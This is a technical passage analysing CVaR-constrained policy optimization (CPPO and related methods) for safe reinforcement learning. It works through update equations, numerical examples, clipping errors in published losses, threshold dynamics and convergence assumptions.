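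The policy step combines the gradient of the clipped surrogate with the hinge penalty, which CPPO leaves unclipped:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \ell_\theta\Big[\nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}} - \frac{\lambda}{N(1-\alpha)}\sum_{i=1}^N (\tilde\eta - D_i)^+\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\xi_i)\Big].$$

The cost form is identical except that $(C_i-\eta)^+$ replaces $(\tilde\eta-D_i)^+$, and the two are equal.

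Algorithm 2 in the paper's appendix gives this step with a different sign. It subtracts $\ell_\theta$ times a bracket in which the penalty and the surrogate gradient both have a plus sign. This is correct for the penalty, but the update would lower the surrogate, making good actions less likely and bad ones more likely. The surrogate needs a minus sign inside the bracket, because the Lagrangian contains $-J$ and the paper's own derivation of its gradient gives the return and the penalty opposite signs. The value-network update in the same algorithm adds the gradient of the squared prediction error instead of subtracting it, which would make the predictions worse. Both errors are probably misprints, since an agent trained this way could hardly have learned to walk, but anyone implementing CPPO from the appendix has to correct them.

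The penalty and the reward are also scaled differently. The surrogate averages over all $NT$ steps in the batch, where $T$ is the episode length, while $\nabla\log P_\theta(\xi_i)$ sums over the $T$ steps of an episode. This makes the penalty about $T$ times heavier relative to the reward than in the Lagrangian, so $\lambda$ in such an implementation does not measure the tradeoff in units of return. With 1,000-step episodes, a multiplier of 0.001 in this formula has the same effect as a multiplier of 1 in the original problem.

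Next comes the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \ell_\lambda\Big(\frac{\sum_i(\tilde\eta - D_i)^+}{N(1-\alpha)} - \tilde\eta + \beta\Big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \ell_\lambda\big(\hat G(\eta) - d\big).$$

Algorithm 2 puts neither a lower nor an upper bound on $\lambda$, although the problem requires $\lambda \ge 0$. An implementation needs at least the lower bound, because a negative $\lambda$ would give the agent a bonus for its worst episodes and move the threshold away from the quantile. Zeng and Dixit include both bounds in their version of the loop.

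The value network, with parameters $\phi$, then takes a step towards the observed rewards-to-go $\hat R_{i,t}$. With the sign corrected, the update is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \frac{\ell_\phi}{NT}\sum_{i,t} 2\big(V_\phi(s_{i,t}) - \hat R_{i,t}\big)\nabla_\phi V_\phi(s_{i,t}).$$

A network that predicted future cost would follow the same rule, with both $V_\phi$ and $\hat R$ negated. Neither version learns anything about the hinge.

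Finally, CPPO replaces the limit with an average over the worst $K$ of the $N$ episodes it has just seen:

$$\beta \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{worst } K} D_i, \qquad d \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{worst } K} C_i.$$

The new limit applies in the next iteration. Ying and colleagues choose $K/N$ larger than the tail fraction $1-\alpha$ in the constraint.

### The same iteration with numbers

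This example uses the ten episode costs from before (0, 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 40 and 90) as one batch, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $K = 3$. Each return is the negative of the episode's cost. The iteration begins with a cost threshold of 23, $\lambda = 0.2$ and a limit of 55 left over from the previous batch, and uses $\ell_\eta = 10$ and $\ell_\lambda = 0.01$.

| Quantity | Return form | Cost form |
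|---|---|---|
| Threshold before the update | −23 | 23 |
| Episodes at or beyond it (2 would be right) | 3 | 3 |
| Threshold after the update | −24 | 24 |
| Nonzero hinge penalties | 1, 16, 66 | 1, 16, 66 |
| Measured tail average | −65.5 | 65.5 |
| Limit in force | −55 | 55 |
| Violation | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Multiplier after the update | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| Limit for the next iteration | −51.7 | 51.7 |

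Three episodes cost at least 23, so the bracket in the threshold update is $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$ and the threshold rises by $10 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1$, from 23 to 24. In the policy step, $\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ equals 1 in this example, so each penalty is the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds 24. Every action in the worst episode gets the same penalty of 66, while the advantages in the surrogate still vary by action.

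The measured tail average is $24 + 83/2 = 65.5$, which is 0.5 above the batch's CVaR of 65 because the threshold is still 1 below the nearest quantile. This average exceeds the limit of 55 by 10.5, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.105. The limit for the next iteration is $(25+40+90)/3 = 51.7$, which is stricter even though the agent exceeded the current one.

### A limit that stays ahead of the policy

Ying and colleagues consider it unreasonable to fix $\beta$ because the policy improves during training. For example, if a simulated robot will eventually earn a return of 3,000, a lower limit of 2,500 is out of reach at the start of training, and a lower limit of 100 soon stops constraining the policy. Once the constraint is slack, $\lambda$ falls to zero and the agent trains with ordinary PPO. With a limit that follows the policy, there is no need to guess the achievable return in advance.

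It also changes what the constraint means. Averaging over more episodes includes milder ones, so the average cost of the worst $K$ is lower than the CVaR unless all $K$ episodes cost the same. In the example, the worst two episodes average 65 and the worst three average 51.7. CPPO therefore requires the worst fifth of the next batch to cost no more, on average, than the worst three tenths of this one, so a policy that had stopped changing would keep failing the constraint indefinitely.

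How much does $\lambda$ rise as a result? Let $T_k$ be the tail average of batch $k$, here 65, and let $W_k$ be the average of its worst $K$ episodes, here 51.7. Their difference $g_k = T_k - W_k$ is the gap, 13.3. In the next iteration the limit is $W_k$. The measured value $\hat G(\eta)$ is at least $T_{k+1}$, because the tail average of a batch is the minimum of $\hat G$ over all thresholds. The multiplier therefore changes by at least

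$$\ell_\lambda\,(T_{k+1} - W_k) = \ell_\lambda\,\big(g_k - (T_k - T_{k+1})\big).$$

So $\lambda$ rises unless the tail average improves by more than the gap in a single iteration. Over $n$ iterations, the successive improvements add up to the total improvement:

$$\lambda_n - \lambda_0 \;\ge\; \ell_\lambda\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} g_k \;-\; (T_0 - T_n)\Big).$$

The floor at zero can only raise $\lambda$, so the inequality still holds. It also holds for the sampled batches, regardless of sampling noise. Because returns are bounded, the total improvement is bounded, but the sum of the gaps keeps growing as long as the worst episodes differ in cost. Suppose training lowers the tail average from 65 to 20 and the gap averages 5. After nine iterations, the gaps have offset the entire improvement. After 1,000 iterations with $\ell_\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier has risen by at least 49.5.

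For normally distributed costs with a constrained tail of 10% and $K/N = 0.2$, the gap is about 0.36 standard deviations. It is zero only if the worst $K$ episodes all have the same cost.

The tail may improve quickly early in training, so the constraint can hold and $\lambda$ can fall. The multiplier thus depends on how fast the tail is improving, and a dangerous policy that improves quickly can get a smaller penalty than a harmless one that has stopped improving. The limit can also loosen. If a bad update doubled every cost in the example, the next limit would be 103.3, whereas a fixed limit would stay at 55.

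Zeng and Dixit (October 2025) also move the limit, but they use the VaR instead of an average over the worst $K$. In return form and in cost form, their rule is

$$\beta_t = 0.3\,\text{VaR}_t + 0.7\,\beta_{t-1}, \qquad d_t = 0.3\,\text{VaR}_t(C) + 0.7\,d_{t-1},$$

where the VaR in the left formula is the corresponding lower quantile of the return. In the ten-episode example any cost from 25 to 40 is a valid quantile, and their definition picks 40. Starting from 55, the limit for an unchanging policy goes to 50.5, then 47.4, and approaches 40. The tail average stays at 65, so the violation approaches 25. A policy can satisfy $\text{CVaR} \le \text{VaR}$ only if no episode costs more than the VaR, and for smoothly varying returns that never happens.

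Because this limit is a moving average, it lags behind an improving policy. If all costs fall by $r$ per iteration, the current limit reflects a VaR that is on average $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ iterations old, and the violation is $25 - 3.3r$. The constraint then holds only if costs fall by at least 7.5 per iteration, compared with 13.3 under CPPO's rule, and costs cannot keep falling at either rate.

Zeng and Dixit write that the schedule "keeps the constraint active" and moves probability out of the lower tail. In optimization, an active constraint is usually one that holds with equality, and $\lambda$ can then settle at a finite value. Here the constraint remains violated, so $\lambda$ rises to $\lambda_{\max}$.

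### What a saturated multiplier does

The limit affects the policy only through $\lambda$. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* notes for a constant limit, it drops out of the constraint's gradient with respect to $\theta$. The same is true of a moving limit, since the algorithm treats it as a constant during each policy step. Once $\lambda$ stays at its cap, changing $d$ changes nothing about the training, provided the constraint remains violated. The agent is simply maximizing

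$$J(\theta) - \lambda_{\max}\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C),$$

a fixed trade-off between the average and the tail. Since $C = -D$, an ordinary episode's return has weight 1 and a tail episode's return has weight $1 + \lambda_{\max}/(1-\alpha)$. With $\lambda_{\max} = 0.5$, a tail episode counts 3 times as much as an ordinary one at $\alpha = 0.75$, and 11 times as much at $\alpha = 0.95$.

In Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm, the cap is a technical device, and the doubling rule raises it whenever it binds. With a moving limit, the same rule would keep doubling the cap forever. In Zeng and Dixit's algorithm, $\lambda_{\max}$ may well determine how much average return the agent gives up for a better tail, although the limit is supposed to determine that.

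Without a cap, as in Algorithm 2, the trade-off keeps shifting until the reward term is negligible next to the penalty, and the method approaches direct minimization of CVaR. Zeng and Dixit chose a constraint partly to avoid that objective, because an agent trained on the tail alone learns little from its good episodes. Ying and colleagues use the Adam optimizer, which roughly normalizes step size, so a growing $\lambda$ would mostly turn the update towards the penalty instead of making it larger.

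How large the multiplier $\lambda$ grows depends on its learning rate $\ell_\lambda$ and the length of training. Neither paper plots $\lambda$. If $\ell_\lambda$ is small enough, $\lambda$ could still be modest when training ends, and the method would then be a tail penalty whose weight grows slowly.

With a safety constraint, an engineer can require the worst tenth of episodes to have an average cost of at most 20, then check the finished policy against that number. A tail penalty with a moving limit doesn't allow this check, because the limit's last value reflects only how the policy compared with its own recent episodes. A tail penalty is still reasonable, particularly if the aim is a robot that copes with surprises and nobody has a specific limit in mind.

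### How much return the constraint can cost

Theorem 4 in Ying and colleagues' paper is meant to show that the constraint doesn't sacrifice too much average return. Let $\pi_s$ be the best policy without the constraint, $\pi_c$ the best policy with it, and $M$ an upper bound on the return of every episode. Then

$$J(\pi_c) \;\ge\; \frac{J(\pi_s) - \alpha M}{1-\alpha}.$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.9$ and the unconstrained policy has an average return of $0.8M$. The bound is then $(0.8M - 0.9M)/0.1 = -M$. If rewards can't be negative, every policy returns at least 0, so the theorem adds no information.

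The bound is easier to judge in terms of the shortfall $M - J(\pi_s)$, because it can be rewritten as

$$J(\pi_c) \;\ge\; M - \frac{M - J(\pi_s)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The constraint can multiply the shortfall from $M$ by as much as $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 20 at $\alpha = 0.95$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, an unconstrained average of $0.95M$ guarantees $0.5M$, and one of $0.99M$ guarantees $0.9M$. The guarantee is useful only when the unconstrained policy is already close to the maximum in nearly every episode, in which case there is little need for a tail constraint.

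The proof contains a simpler and stronger result. If $\pi_s$ already meets the constraint, then $\pi_c$ is as good as $\pi_s$ and there is nothing to show. Otherwise the worst $1-\alpha$ of its episodes average less than $\beta$ and the rest return at most $M$, so

$$J(\pi_s) < (1-\alpha)\beta + \alpha M, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \beta > \frac{J(\pi_s)-\alpha M}{1-\alpha}.$$

The constrained policy's worst episodes average at least $\beta$, and its overall average cannot be lower than their average, so $J(\pi_c) \ge \beta$. When the constraint matters, $\beta$ is therefore a better lower bound than the theorem's. With $\beta = 0.5M$ in the example above, the constrained policy must average at least $0.5M$, while the theorem guarantees only $-M$.

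The theorem's bound is weak because it has to hold for every possible $\beta$, and no bound that does so could be much tighter. For example, an unconstrained policy might return $M$ in 90% of episodes and $-M$ in the rest, for an average of $0.8M$. If the only alternative always returns slightly more than $-M$, and $\beta$ is set to exactly that return, the constraint forces the agent to switch, and its average return falls to just above $-M$.

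Both bounds apply to the exact solution of a problem in which $\beta$ is fixed and some policy can meet it. CPPO changes $\beta$ after every batch and takes only a few gradient steps towards solving each new problem, so neither bound applies to the policy it returns.

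## Combining the hinge penalty with the clipped policy step

PPO's clipped surrogate uses a separate advantage for each action, which can be positive or negative. The hinge penalty, $h = (C-\eta)^+$, is a single nonnegative number for a whole episode. With the threshold at the quantile, it is zero in most episodes. In the ten-episode example with $\eta = 25$, eight episodes have a penalty of 0 and the other two have penalties of 15 and 65. Adding the hinge to PPO requires deciding whether to apply clipping to it and how to divide one penalty among perhaps a thousand actions.

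### A penalty outside the clip

In Ying and colleagues' Algorithm 2, the CPPO policy step adds the hinge penalty outside the clip, as a plain score-function term with weight $\lambda/(1-\alpha)$. Clipping can therefore set the reward gradient for an action to zero, but it doesn't affect the penalty gradient. The weight is $10\lambda$ at $\alpha = 0.9$ and $100\lambda$ at $\alpha = 0.99$.

A larger factor does not make the penalty stronger on average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* derives that, with the threshold at the true quantile, $1/(1-\alpha)$ cancels against the probability $1-\alpha$ of sampling a tail episode. What grows is the noise. For a batch of $N$ episodes, the variance of the estimated gradient, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, is at least

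$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)N}.$$

With 50 episodes this is 0.18 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 1.98 at $\alpha = 0.99$. The real figure is probably much higher, because the score $\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\xi)$ adds up randomness from every step of the episode. At $\alpha = 0.99$, about 60% of such batches contain no tail episode and so give no penalty gradient. When a tail episode does appear, its excess enters the update with weight $100\lambda/50 = 2\lambda$, ten times its weight at $\alpha = 0.9$. The penalty therefore causes rare, large policy steps, which are the ones that most need a limit.

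Taking several gradient steps on one batch causes another problem, because CPPO's penalty has no probability ratio to correct for the change in the policy since the batch was collected. For a single action, $\log \pi_\theta$ differs from $\log \rho$ only by a constant, so the slope of the penalty in $\rho$ is proportional to $h/\rho$. The penalty therefore pushes the action's probability down harder as the action becomes less likely, and the push never stops because $\log\rho$ has no lower bound. Algorithm 2 avoids this by taking only one policy step per batch, but every ratio then equals 1, so PPO's clipping has no effect on the reward term either.

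### Zeng and Dixit's clipped hinge

Zeng and Dixit call the direct score-function update fragile and replace it. In the notation used here, the loss that their policy step minimizes is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho \hat A,\, g(\varepsilon,\hat A))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(\rho\, \tilde h,\, g(\delta,\tilde h))\big],$$

where $g(\varepsilon, x)$ is $(1+\varepsilon)x$ if $x \ge 0$ and $(1-\varepsilon)x$ if $x < 0$. The first term is PPO's clipped surrogate in a shorter form. The second multiplies the hinge by the probability ratio and clips it with its own width $\delta$. The tilde on $\tilde h$ marks a hinge computed from a truncated rollout, with a value network's prediction in place of the missing steps.

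The formula does not specify which step's ratio multiplies an episode's hinge. The natural reading applies the penalty to every action in the rollout, each with its own ratio. An exact correction would multiply all the ratios together, which is impractical because a hundred ratios of 1.05 have a product of about 131. At the first gradient step on a batch, the two versions have gradients in the same direction, but the directions diverge as the policy changes. If the hinge term also averages over steps, as the surrogate does, the new loss removes the mismatch that makes CPPO's printed penalty $T$ times too large.

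Zeng and Dixit want clipping to stop extreme tail returns from producing unbounded penalty gradients when the tail is small. Clipping can only partly do this, because it acts on the ratio and does not change $h$. At $\rho = 1$, an episode with a very large excess still has a very large gradient. Clipping can limit how far repeated steps on the same batch move the policy, provided it sets the gradient to zero on the correct side.

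### A minimum where a maximum belongs

In the printed loss it is on the wrong side. The hinge is never negative, so $g(\delta,h) = (1+\delta)h$ and the penalty is

$$\min\big(\rho h,\,(1+\delta)h\big).$$

The clipped penalty has slope $h$ in $\rho$ while $\rho < 1+\delta$ and zero slope beyond that. The policy step minimizes this penalty, so a positive slope makes the action less likely. The gradient disappears once an action from a bad episode has become much more likely, which is when the correction is needed. If the action has already become much less likely, the full gradient remains and continues to reduce its probability.

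The standard form follows from treating the penalty as a negative advantage. Putting $\hat A = -h$ into PPO's surrogate gives

$$\min\big(-\rho h,\,-(1-\delta)h\big) = -\max\big(\rho h,\,(1-\delta)h\big),$$

and since PPO maximizes its surrogate, the loss to minimize is $\max(\rho h, (1-\delta)h)$. The table compares the slopes for $\delta = 0.2$. CPPO's term is included for the case where an implementation takes several steps per batch.

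| Ratio $\rho$ | Printed loss | Its slope | Standard loss | Its slope | Slope of CPPO's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $0.7h$ | $h$ | $0.8h$ | 0 | $1.43h$ |
| 1 | $h$ | $h$ | $h$ | $h$ | $h$ |
| 1.3 | $1.2h$ | 0 | $1.3h$ | $h$ | $0.77h$ |

Suppose an action with an advantage of $+2$ occurs in the worst of the ten episodes, where $h = 65$. Let $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.8$, so that $\lambda/(1-\alpha) = 1$. At $\rho = 1$, the slope of the combined objective (reward minus penalty) is $2 - 65 = -63$, so the action becomes less likely. Under the standard form, the penalty's slope is zero below $\rho = 0.8$ while the reward's slope is still 2, so the ratio settles near 0.8. Under the printed form, the combined slope is still $-63$ even at $\rho = 0.1$, and the action can lose nearly all of its probability in one batch.

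The error is in the equation as printed, and the code may differ. The most likely explanation is that $g$, which is correct for a quantity being maximized, was put into a term being minimized without changing its sign. Zeng and Dixit's Algorithm 1 shows only one policy step per batch, which is taken at $\rho = 1$, where all the slopes in the table agree. The error therefore matters only if the implementation takes several steps per batch, as PPO normally does.

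Other work on constrained PPO uses the maximum. *CSPO* (2026) uses the clipped cost surrogate $\max(\rho \hat A^C, \text{clip}(\rho)\hat A^C)$, where $\hat A^C$ is the cost advantage. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies $\hat A^C$ by $\max(\rho, \text{clip}(\rho))$. The two forms agree when the cost advantage is positive. When it is negative, the second form has the same fault as the printed hinge loss, because it keeps raising the probability of a safe action that is already much more likely than under the old policy and stops raising it for one that has become less likely. Either form would work for a raw hinge, which is never negative.

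*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also adds a hinge to a ratio-based objective, but applies it to the violation of the whole constraint, so the penalty is zero for every episode when the policy meets the constraint. The CVaR hinge applies to each episode separately, so even a policy well within its limit has penalized episodes as long as $\lambda$ is positive.

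### One penalty for every action in the episode

Even when clipped correctly, the hinge penalty is a crude signal. If a robot falls at step 900, every action in the episode receives the same penalty, including any taken after the fall. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) considers the same problem in the plain CVaR policy gradient, which weights an episode's score by its excess beyond the quantile and is equivalent to CPPO's penalty term without the reward term. The paper attributes this gradient's poor record in practice to the lack of a learned baseline and the use of an episode's total return, where ordinary methods use only the rewards that follow each action.

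A baseline is a number that the algorithm subtracts from the penalty before multiplying by the score. A constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the ten-episode example, the average penalty is 8. Subtracting it turns the penalties of 15 and 65 into 7 and 57, and gives the other eight episodes $-8$ each, which is a small bonus. The update can then make the actions in those eight episodes more likely, whereas with the raw hinge it can only make sampled actions less likely. But the baseline reduces the noise only slightly, lowering the mean squared penalty from 445 to 381. A larger reduction needs a network that predicts the final hinge from the current state and the cost so far, so that each action gets credit only for changing the prediction. CPPO's value network predicts reward instead. Lee and colleagues' per-step hinge avoids this difficulty.

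Once the algorithm subtracts a baseline, the adjusted penalty $h'$ can be positive or negative. The loss then needs the general form $\max(\rho h', \text{clip}(\rho)h')$, because the shortcut that uses only the lower clipping bound $1-\delta$ no longer works.

Repeated passes over one batch make the policy depend more heavily on the few tail episodes. With ten passes, the two penalized episodes in the example supply the whole tail signal ten times, and the policy may overfit to chance details of those episodes. The threshold also stays fixed during these passes because the algorithm updates it only once per batch. If the policy improves and its quantile falls from 25 to 15, the penalty still measures the excess over 25. Correct clipping helps with both problems by keeping the policy closer to the one that produced the data.

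### A return that ends in a prediction

The hinge requires an episode's total, but parallel simulators usually collect short segments from thousands of robots at once, and waiting for every episode to finish wastes time. Zeng and Dixit therefore cut each rollout after $T$ steps and let the value network $V$ supply the rest:

$$\tilde D = \sum_{t<T}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T V(s_T), \qquad \tilde C = -\tilde D.$$

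For ordinary advantage estimates this kind of bootstrapping is routine. In a tail measure it causes a bias even if $V$ is perfect, because $V$ is an average over possible futures and averaging removes the bad ones. The hinge is convex, so for any rollout $\xi_T$,

$$\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid \xi_T]-\eta\big)^+ \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)^+ \mid \xi_T\big].$$

The left side is the bootstrapped hinge and the right side is the true expected hinge. The erratic policy has a cost of 5 in 95% of episodes and 105 in the rest. If its disasters always happen after the cut and nothing earlier predicts them, every rollout has a bootstrapped cost of 10, and the measured CVaR at $\alpha = 0.9$ is 10 instead of 55. With a constant reward per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the prediction makes up 79% of the total for a 24-step rollout and 37% for a 100-step one, so the measured CVaR can miss much of the tail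 when rollouts are short.

If each new rollout starts where the previous one stopped, as is common in parallel simulators, a disaster such as a fall that happens after one rollout ends will still appear in a later one. The later rollout's bootstrapped return covers the episode only from the middle onward. The threshold follows a quantile of these returns, which may differ from the quantile of complete-episode returns that the constraint refers to. An inaccurate value network can also make the bootstrapped returns too high or too low, especially early in training.

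### Capping good episodes instead

Mead and colleagues drop the constraint and optimize CVaR directly. They keep every episode in the batch but replace any return above a cap $c$ with $c$, then train with ordinary PPO on the result. This looks like a different idea from the hinge, but the objective is the same one shifted by a constant:

$$\min(D, c) = c - (c-D)^+.$$

With $c = -\eta$, the last term is the hinge penalty, so for a fixed cap, maximizing the average capped return is the same as minimizing the average hinge. In the ten-episode example with a cap of $-25$, eight episodes have a capped return of $-25$ and the other two have $-40$ and $-90$. The mean is $-33$. Subtracting it gives $+8$ for each of the eight episodes and $-7$ and $-57$ for the other two. These are the earlier baseline-adjusted penalties with the sign reversed.

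The gain is in the estimation. The capped return has a natural division into step rewards,

$$r_t^{\text{cap}} = \min(R_t, c) - \min(R_{t-1}, c),$$

where $R_t$ is the sum of rewards up to step $t$. Suppose the steps of an episode cost 10, 10, 30 and 40, with a cap of $-25$. The running return goes from $-10$ to $-20$, $-50$ and $-90$, so the adjusted costs are 0, 0, 25 and 40, which add up to the hinge of 65. Actions after the last costly step then receive no penalty, and PPO's value network, trained on the adjusted rewards, provides the missing baseline. Mead and colleagues also add the running return to the state, so the policy can tell how close it is to the cap.

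They prove that the best policy for the capped objective is also the best for CVaR if the cap equals the VaR of the CVaR-optimal policy $\pi^*$. The threshold formula gives a short proof. Let $\eta^*$ be the VaR of $\pi^*$ in cost form. For any policy $\pi$,

$$G(\pi,\eta^*) \ge \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) \ge \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi^*) = G(\pi^*,\eta^*),$$

so $\pi^*$ minimizes $G$ at that threshold, and any other minimizer has the same CVaR. Nobody knows $\eta^*$ in advance. The algorithm moves the cap part of the way towards the current policy's measured VaR after each batch and never lets it fall below a chosen floor. The floor prevents a flat tail, in which all the worst episodes are equally bad and the gradient vanishes.

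In a maze with a randomly present guard, where the objective depended on the worst 5% of episodes, all six capped runs found the CVaR-optimal detour. PPO trained only on the worst 5% found it in two of six runs, and no run of the plain CVaR gradient reached the goal. Setting the floor at the theoretically correct cap led training to the short, risky path, while a much lower floor allowed it to find the detour. In a modified lunar-landing task, the floor that worked came from a risk-neutral policy that took another 400,000 steps to train.

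Return capping gives the agent no reason to improve an episode that is already above the cap, whereas CPPO still rewards the agent for a higher return.

### Training comparisons

Zeng and Dixit compared these designs on a simulated four-legged robot walking on flat ground, with 10 runs per method and a tail of 25% ($\alpha = 0.75$). Their method learned more slowly than PPO at first but reached a similar average return. CPPO, which they describe as their method without clipping or bootstrapped returns, was unstable and converged more slowly. Return-capped PPO and a method with a learned return distribution behaved similarly for most of training, and Zeng and Dixit report that both learned less from successes.

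The result supports the new design as a whole but does not isolate the effect of clipping. The CPPO runs also lacked bootstrapping, and if they kept the printed scaling, an overweight penalty alone could explain the instability. The curves show average return, which favours methods with a reward term over those that optimize only the tail. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the factor $\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ is only $4\lambda$, so the comparison does not test the small tails where an unclipped penalty should cause the most trouble.

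*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* includes a test with a 2% tail and 30 runs per method. The table gives the average share of episodes that exceeded the cost limit in the second half of training. A policy that meets the CVaR constraint would exceed the limit in at most 2% of episodes. CVaR-CPO enforces a CVaR constraint with a trust region, which directly limits how far each update can move the policy, and uses a network to predict the distribution of costs.

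| Task | PPO | CPPO | CVaR-CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on an energy budget | 69.4% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Reaching a target among hazards | 51.2% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Crossing an icy grid | 30.8% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

CPPO's penalty clearly had an effect on the first two tasks, but not enough to meet the constraint. On the icy grid, CPPO did worse than unconstrained PPO. CVaR-CPO's better results fit the view that a tail penalty needs a limit on the policy step, but its cost network may account for some or all of the difference.

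## Rules for moving the threshold

Clipping limits how far the hinge penalty can push the policy, but which episodes get a penalty depends on how the algorithm moves the threshold $\eta$. In cost form, CPPO's counting rule is

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \ell_\eta\,\lambda\,B, \qquad B = 1 - \frac{\#\{i : C_i \ge \eta\}}{N(1-\alpha)}.$$

Other algorithms drop the factor $\lambda$, take many steps per batch, or replace the step with a sort.

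### The counting step and its factor λ

The counting step uses only the total costs of the episodes in the batch. $B$ averages zero when a fraction $1-\alpha$ of episodes cost at least $\eta$, so the step is right on average even for small batches. $B$ always lies between $-\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and 1, so the threshold can fall by at most $\ell_\eta\lambda$ per iteration, but at $\alpha = 0.9$ it can rise by up to nine times that amount.

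The lower speed is a problem when the threshold starts too high or the policy improves quickly. With $\ell_\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, a threshold of 100 needs at least 37,500 iterations to reach a quantile of 25. While the threshold is above every cost, the hinge is zero and the measured tail cost equals $\eta$. If $\eta$ exceeds the limit $d$, $\lambda$ rises by $\ell_\lambda(\eta - d)$ per iteration, which makes the threshold fall faster. But by the time the threshold comes down, $\lambda$ has grown for reasons unrelated to the policy's actual tail.

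The threshold stops moving when $\lambda = 0$. With exact expectations, a frozen threshold can't hide a violation, because $\lambda$ can stay at zero only while $G(\eta) \le d$, and the CVaR is never larger than $G(\eta)$. It can, however, cause a false alarm. Suppose all ten costs in the running example halve while $\lambda$ is zero, so that the CVaR falls from 65 to 32.5 but the threshold stays at 60. With a limit of 55, $G(60) = 60$ looks like a violation, so $\lambda$ becomes positive and the threshold moves again. The first penalties after the false alarm are based on the outdated threshold.

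Dropping $\lambda$ from the update avoids the freeze, because the threshold then keeps following the quantile even while the constraint is slack. For any fixed policy, the threshold's target stays the same, since a positive $\lambda$ changes only how fast the threshold moves.

An adaptive optimizer has a similar effect as long as $\lambda$ is positive. Adam divides each step by a running root mean square of recent gradients, so a constant $\lambda$ cancels. If $\lambda$ drops to exactly zero, the gradient vanishes, but with Adam's usual settings the threshold still moves a distance of about nine steps before it stops. Adam also ties the step size to the learning rate instead of the scale of the costs. At a rate of 0.001, moving the threshold by 50 takes roughly 50,000 updates. Ying and colleagues report using Adam for all algorithms but do not say whether this included the threshold, and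 their printed update is a plain gradient step.

### Three variables at three speeds

The threshold chases a quantile that moves with the policy, and the policy responds to a penalty that depends on the threshold and the multiplier. Chow and colleagues make this analysable by separating the speeds. In their algorithm for complete episodes, the threshold moves fastest, the policy more slowly, and the multiplier slowest. Each learning rate shrinks with the iteration number $k$ so that

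$$\sum_k \ell_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \ell_k^2 < \infty, \qquad \frac{\ell_{\theta,k}}{\ell_{\eta,k}} \to 0, \qquad \frac{\ell_{\lambda,k}}{\ell_{\theta,k}} \to 0.$$

The infinite sum lets each variable move as far as it needs to, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of sampling noise shrink to zero. For example, $\ell_\eta = k^{-0.6}$, $\ell_\theta = k^{-0.8}$ and $\ell_\lambda = k^{-1}$ meet all the conditions. With these rates, the threshold's learning rate after 10,000 iterations is about 6 times the policy's and 40 times the multiplier's.

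The proof treats the variables in order, from fastest to slowest. The threshold changes fastest, so the policy and multiplier are almost constant while it updates. Since $G$ is convex in $\eta$, the threshold converges to a quantile of the current policy's cost. The policy then descends as if the threshold were always optimal, until it reaches a stationary point for the current multiplier. Finally, the multiplier climbs towards a local maximum. Chow and colleagues conclude that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a local saddle point of the Lagrangian, and that the policy at that point is locally optimal for the constrained problem.

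Kim, Cho and colleagues say in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* that all earlier methods for CVaR constraints guaranteed only local convergence. Sootla and colleagues raise a separate doubt. Earlier work had shown that an optimal policy for unconstrained CVaR problems must depend on the current state and the accumulated cost. As far as they know, that work did not discuss what form the optimal policy takes when CVaR is a constraint, so a policy that is locally optimal within the chosen class may be worse than one outside it.

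PPO implementations usually break several assumptions of the theorem. With constant learning rates, the noise never dies out. If $s = \ell_\eta\lambda$ is the effective step size and $f(q)$ the density of the cost at the quantile, a threshold following a fixed policy keeps fluctuating with variance

$$\text{Var}(\eta) \approx \frac{s\,\alpha}{2N f(q)}.$$

For normally distributed costs with standard deviation 1, $\alpha = 0.9$, $N = 50$ and $s = 0.1$, the threshold fluctuates by about 0.07. Dividing $s$ by ten reduces this to about 0.02 but makes the threshold ten times slower to respond.

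Constant rates also don't keep the speeds in order. The threshold's speed includes $\lambda$, so it slows down whenever the constraint loosens, even if the policy is still changing quickly. Reusing batches makes this worse. Ten passes over a batch split into 32 parts are 320 policy steps, against one step for the threshold, so the variable that should be fastest can easily become the slowest. (Lee and colleagues reverse the order on purpose and update their threshold in a slower outer loop.)

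The theorem also assumes that the policy follows the gradient of the Lagrangian, apart from noise that averages out. PPO's clipping and learned value estimates both bias its updates. Chow and colleagues also require the policy's probabilities to vary smoothly with its parameters, which must stay in a bounded set. A neural network can satisfy this if it has smooth activation functions and bounded weights, but common networks have neither. CPPO also moves its limit during training, so the multiplier has no fixed problem to converge on. The 2017 theorem therefore does not show that PPO with a learned threshold works, although it may still work.

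### Searching over thresholds

In the two-policy example, training stays stuck with the threshold at 5 and an erratic policy, even when the speeds are perfectly separated. Kim and colleagues avoid gradient descent on the threshold for a similar reason. They could not show that the search over thresholds is convex, so descent might stop at a poor local solution.

Their algorithm, SRCPO, learns a policy for each threshold and a probability distribution over thresholds. It scores each threshold by

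$$S(\eta) = J(\pi_\eta) - K\big(G(\pi_\eta,\eta) - d\big)^+,$$

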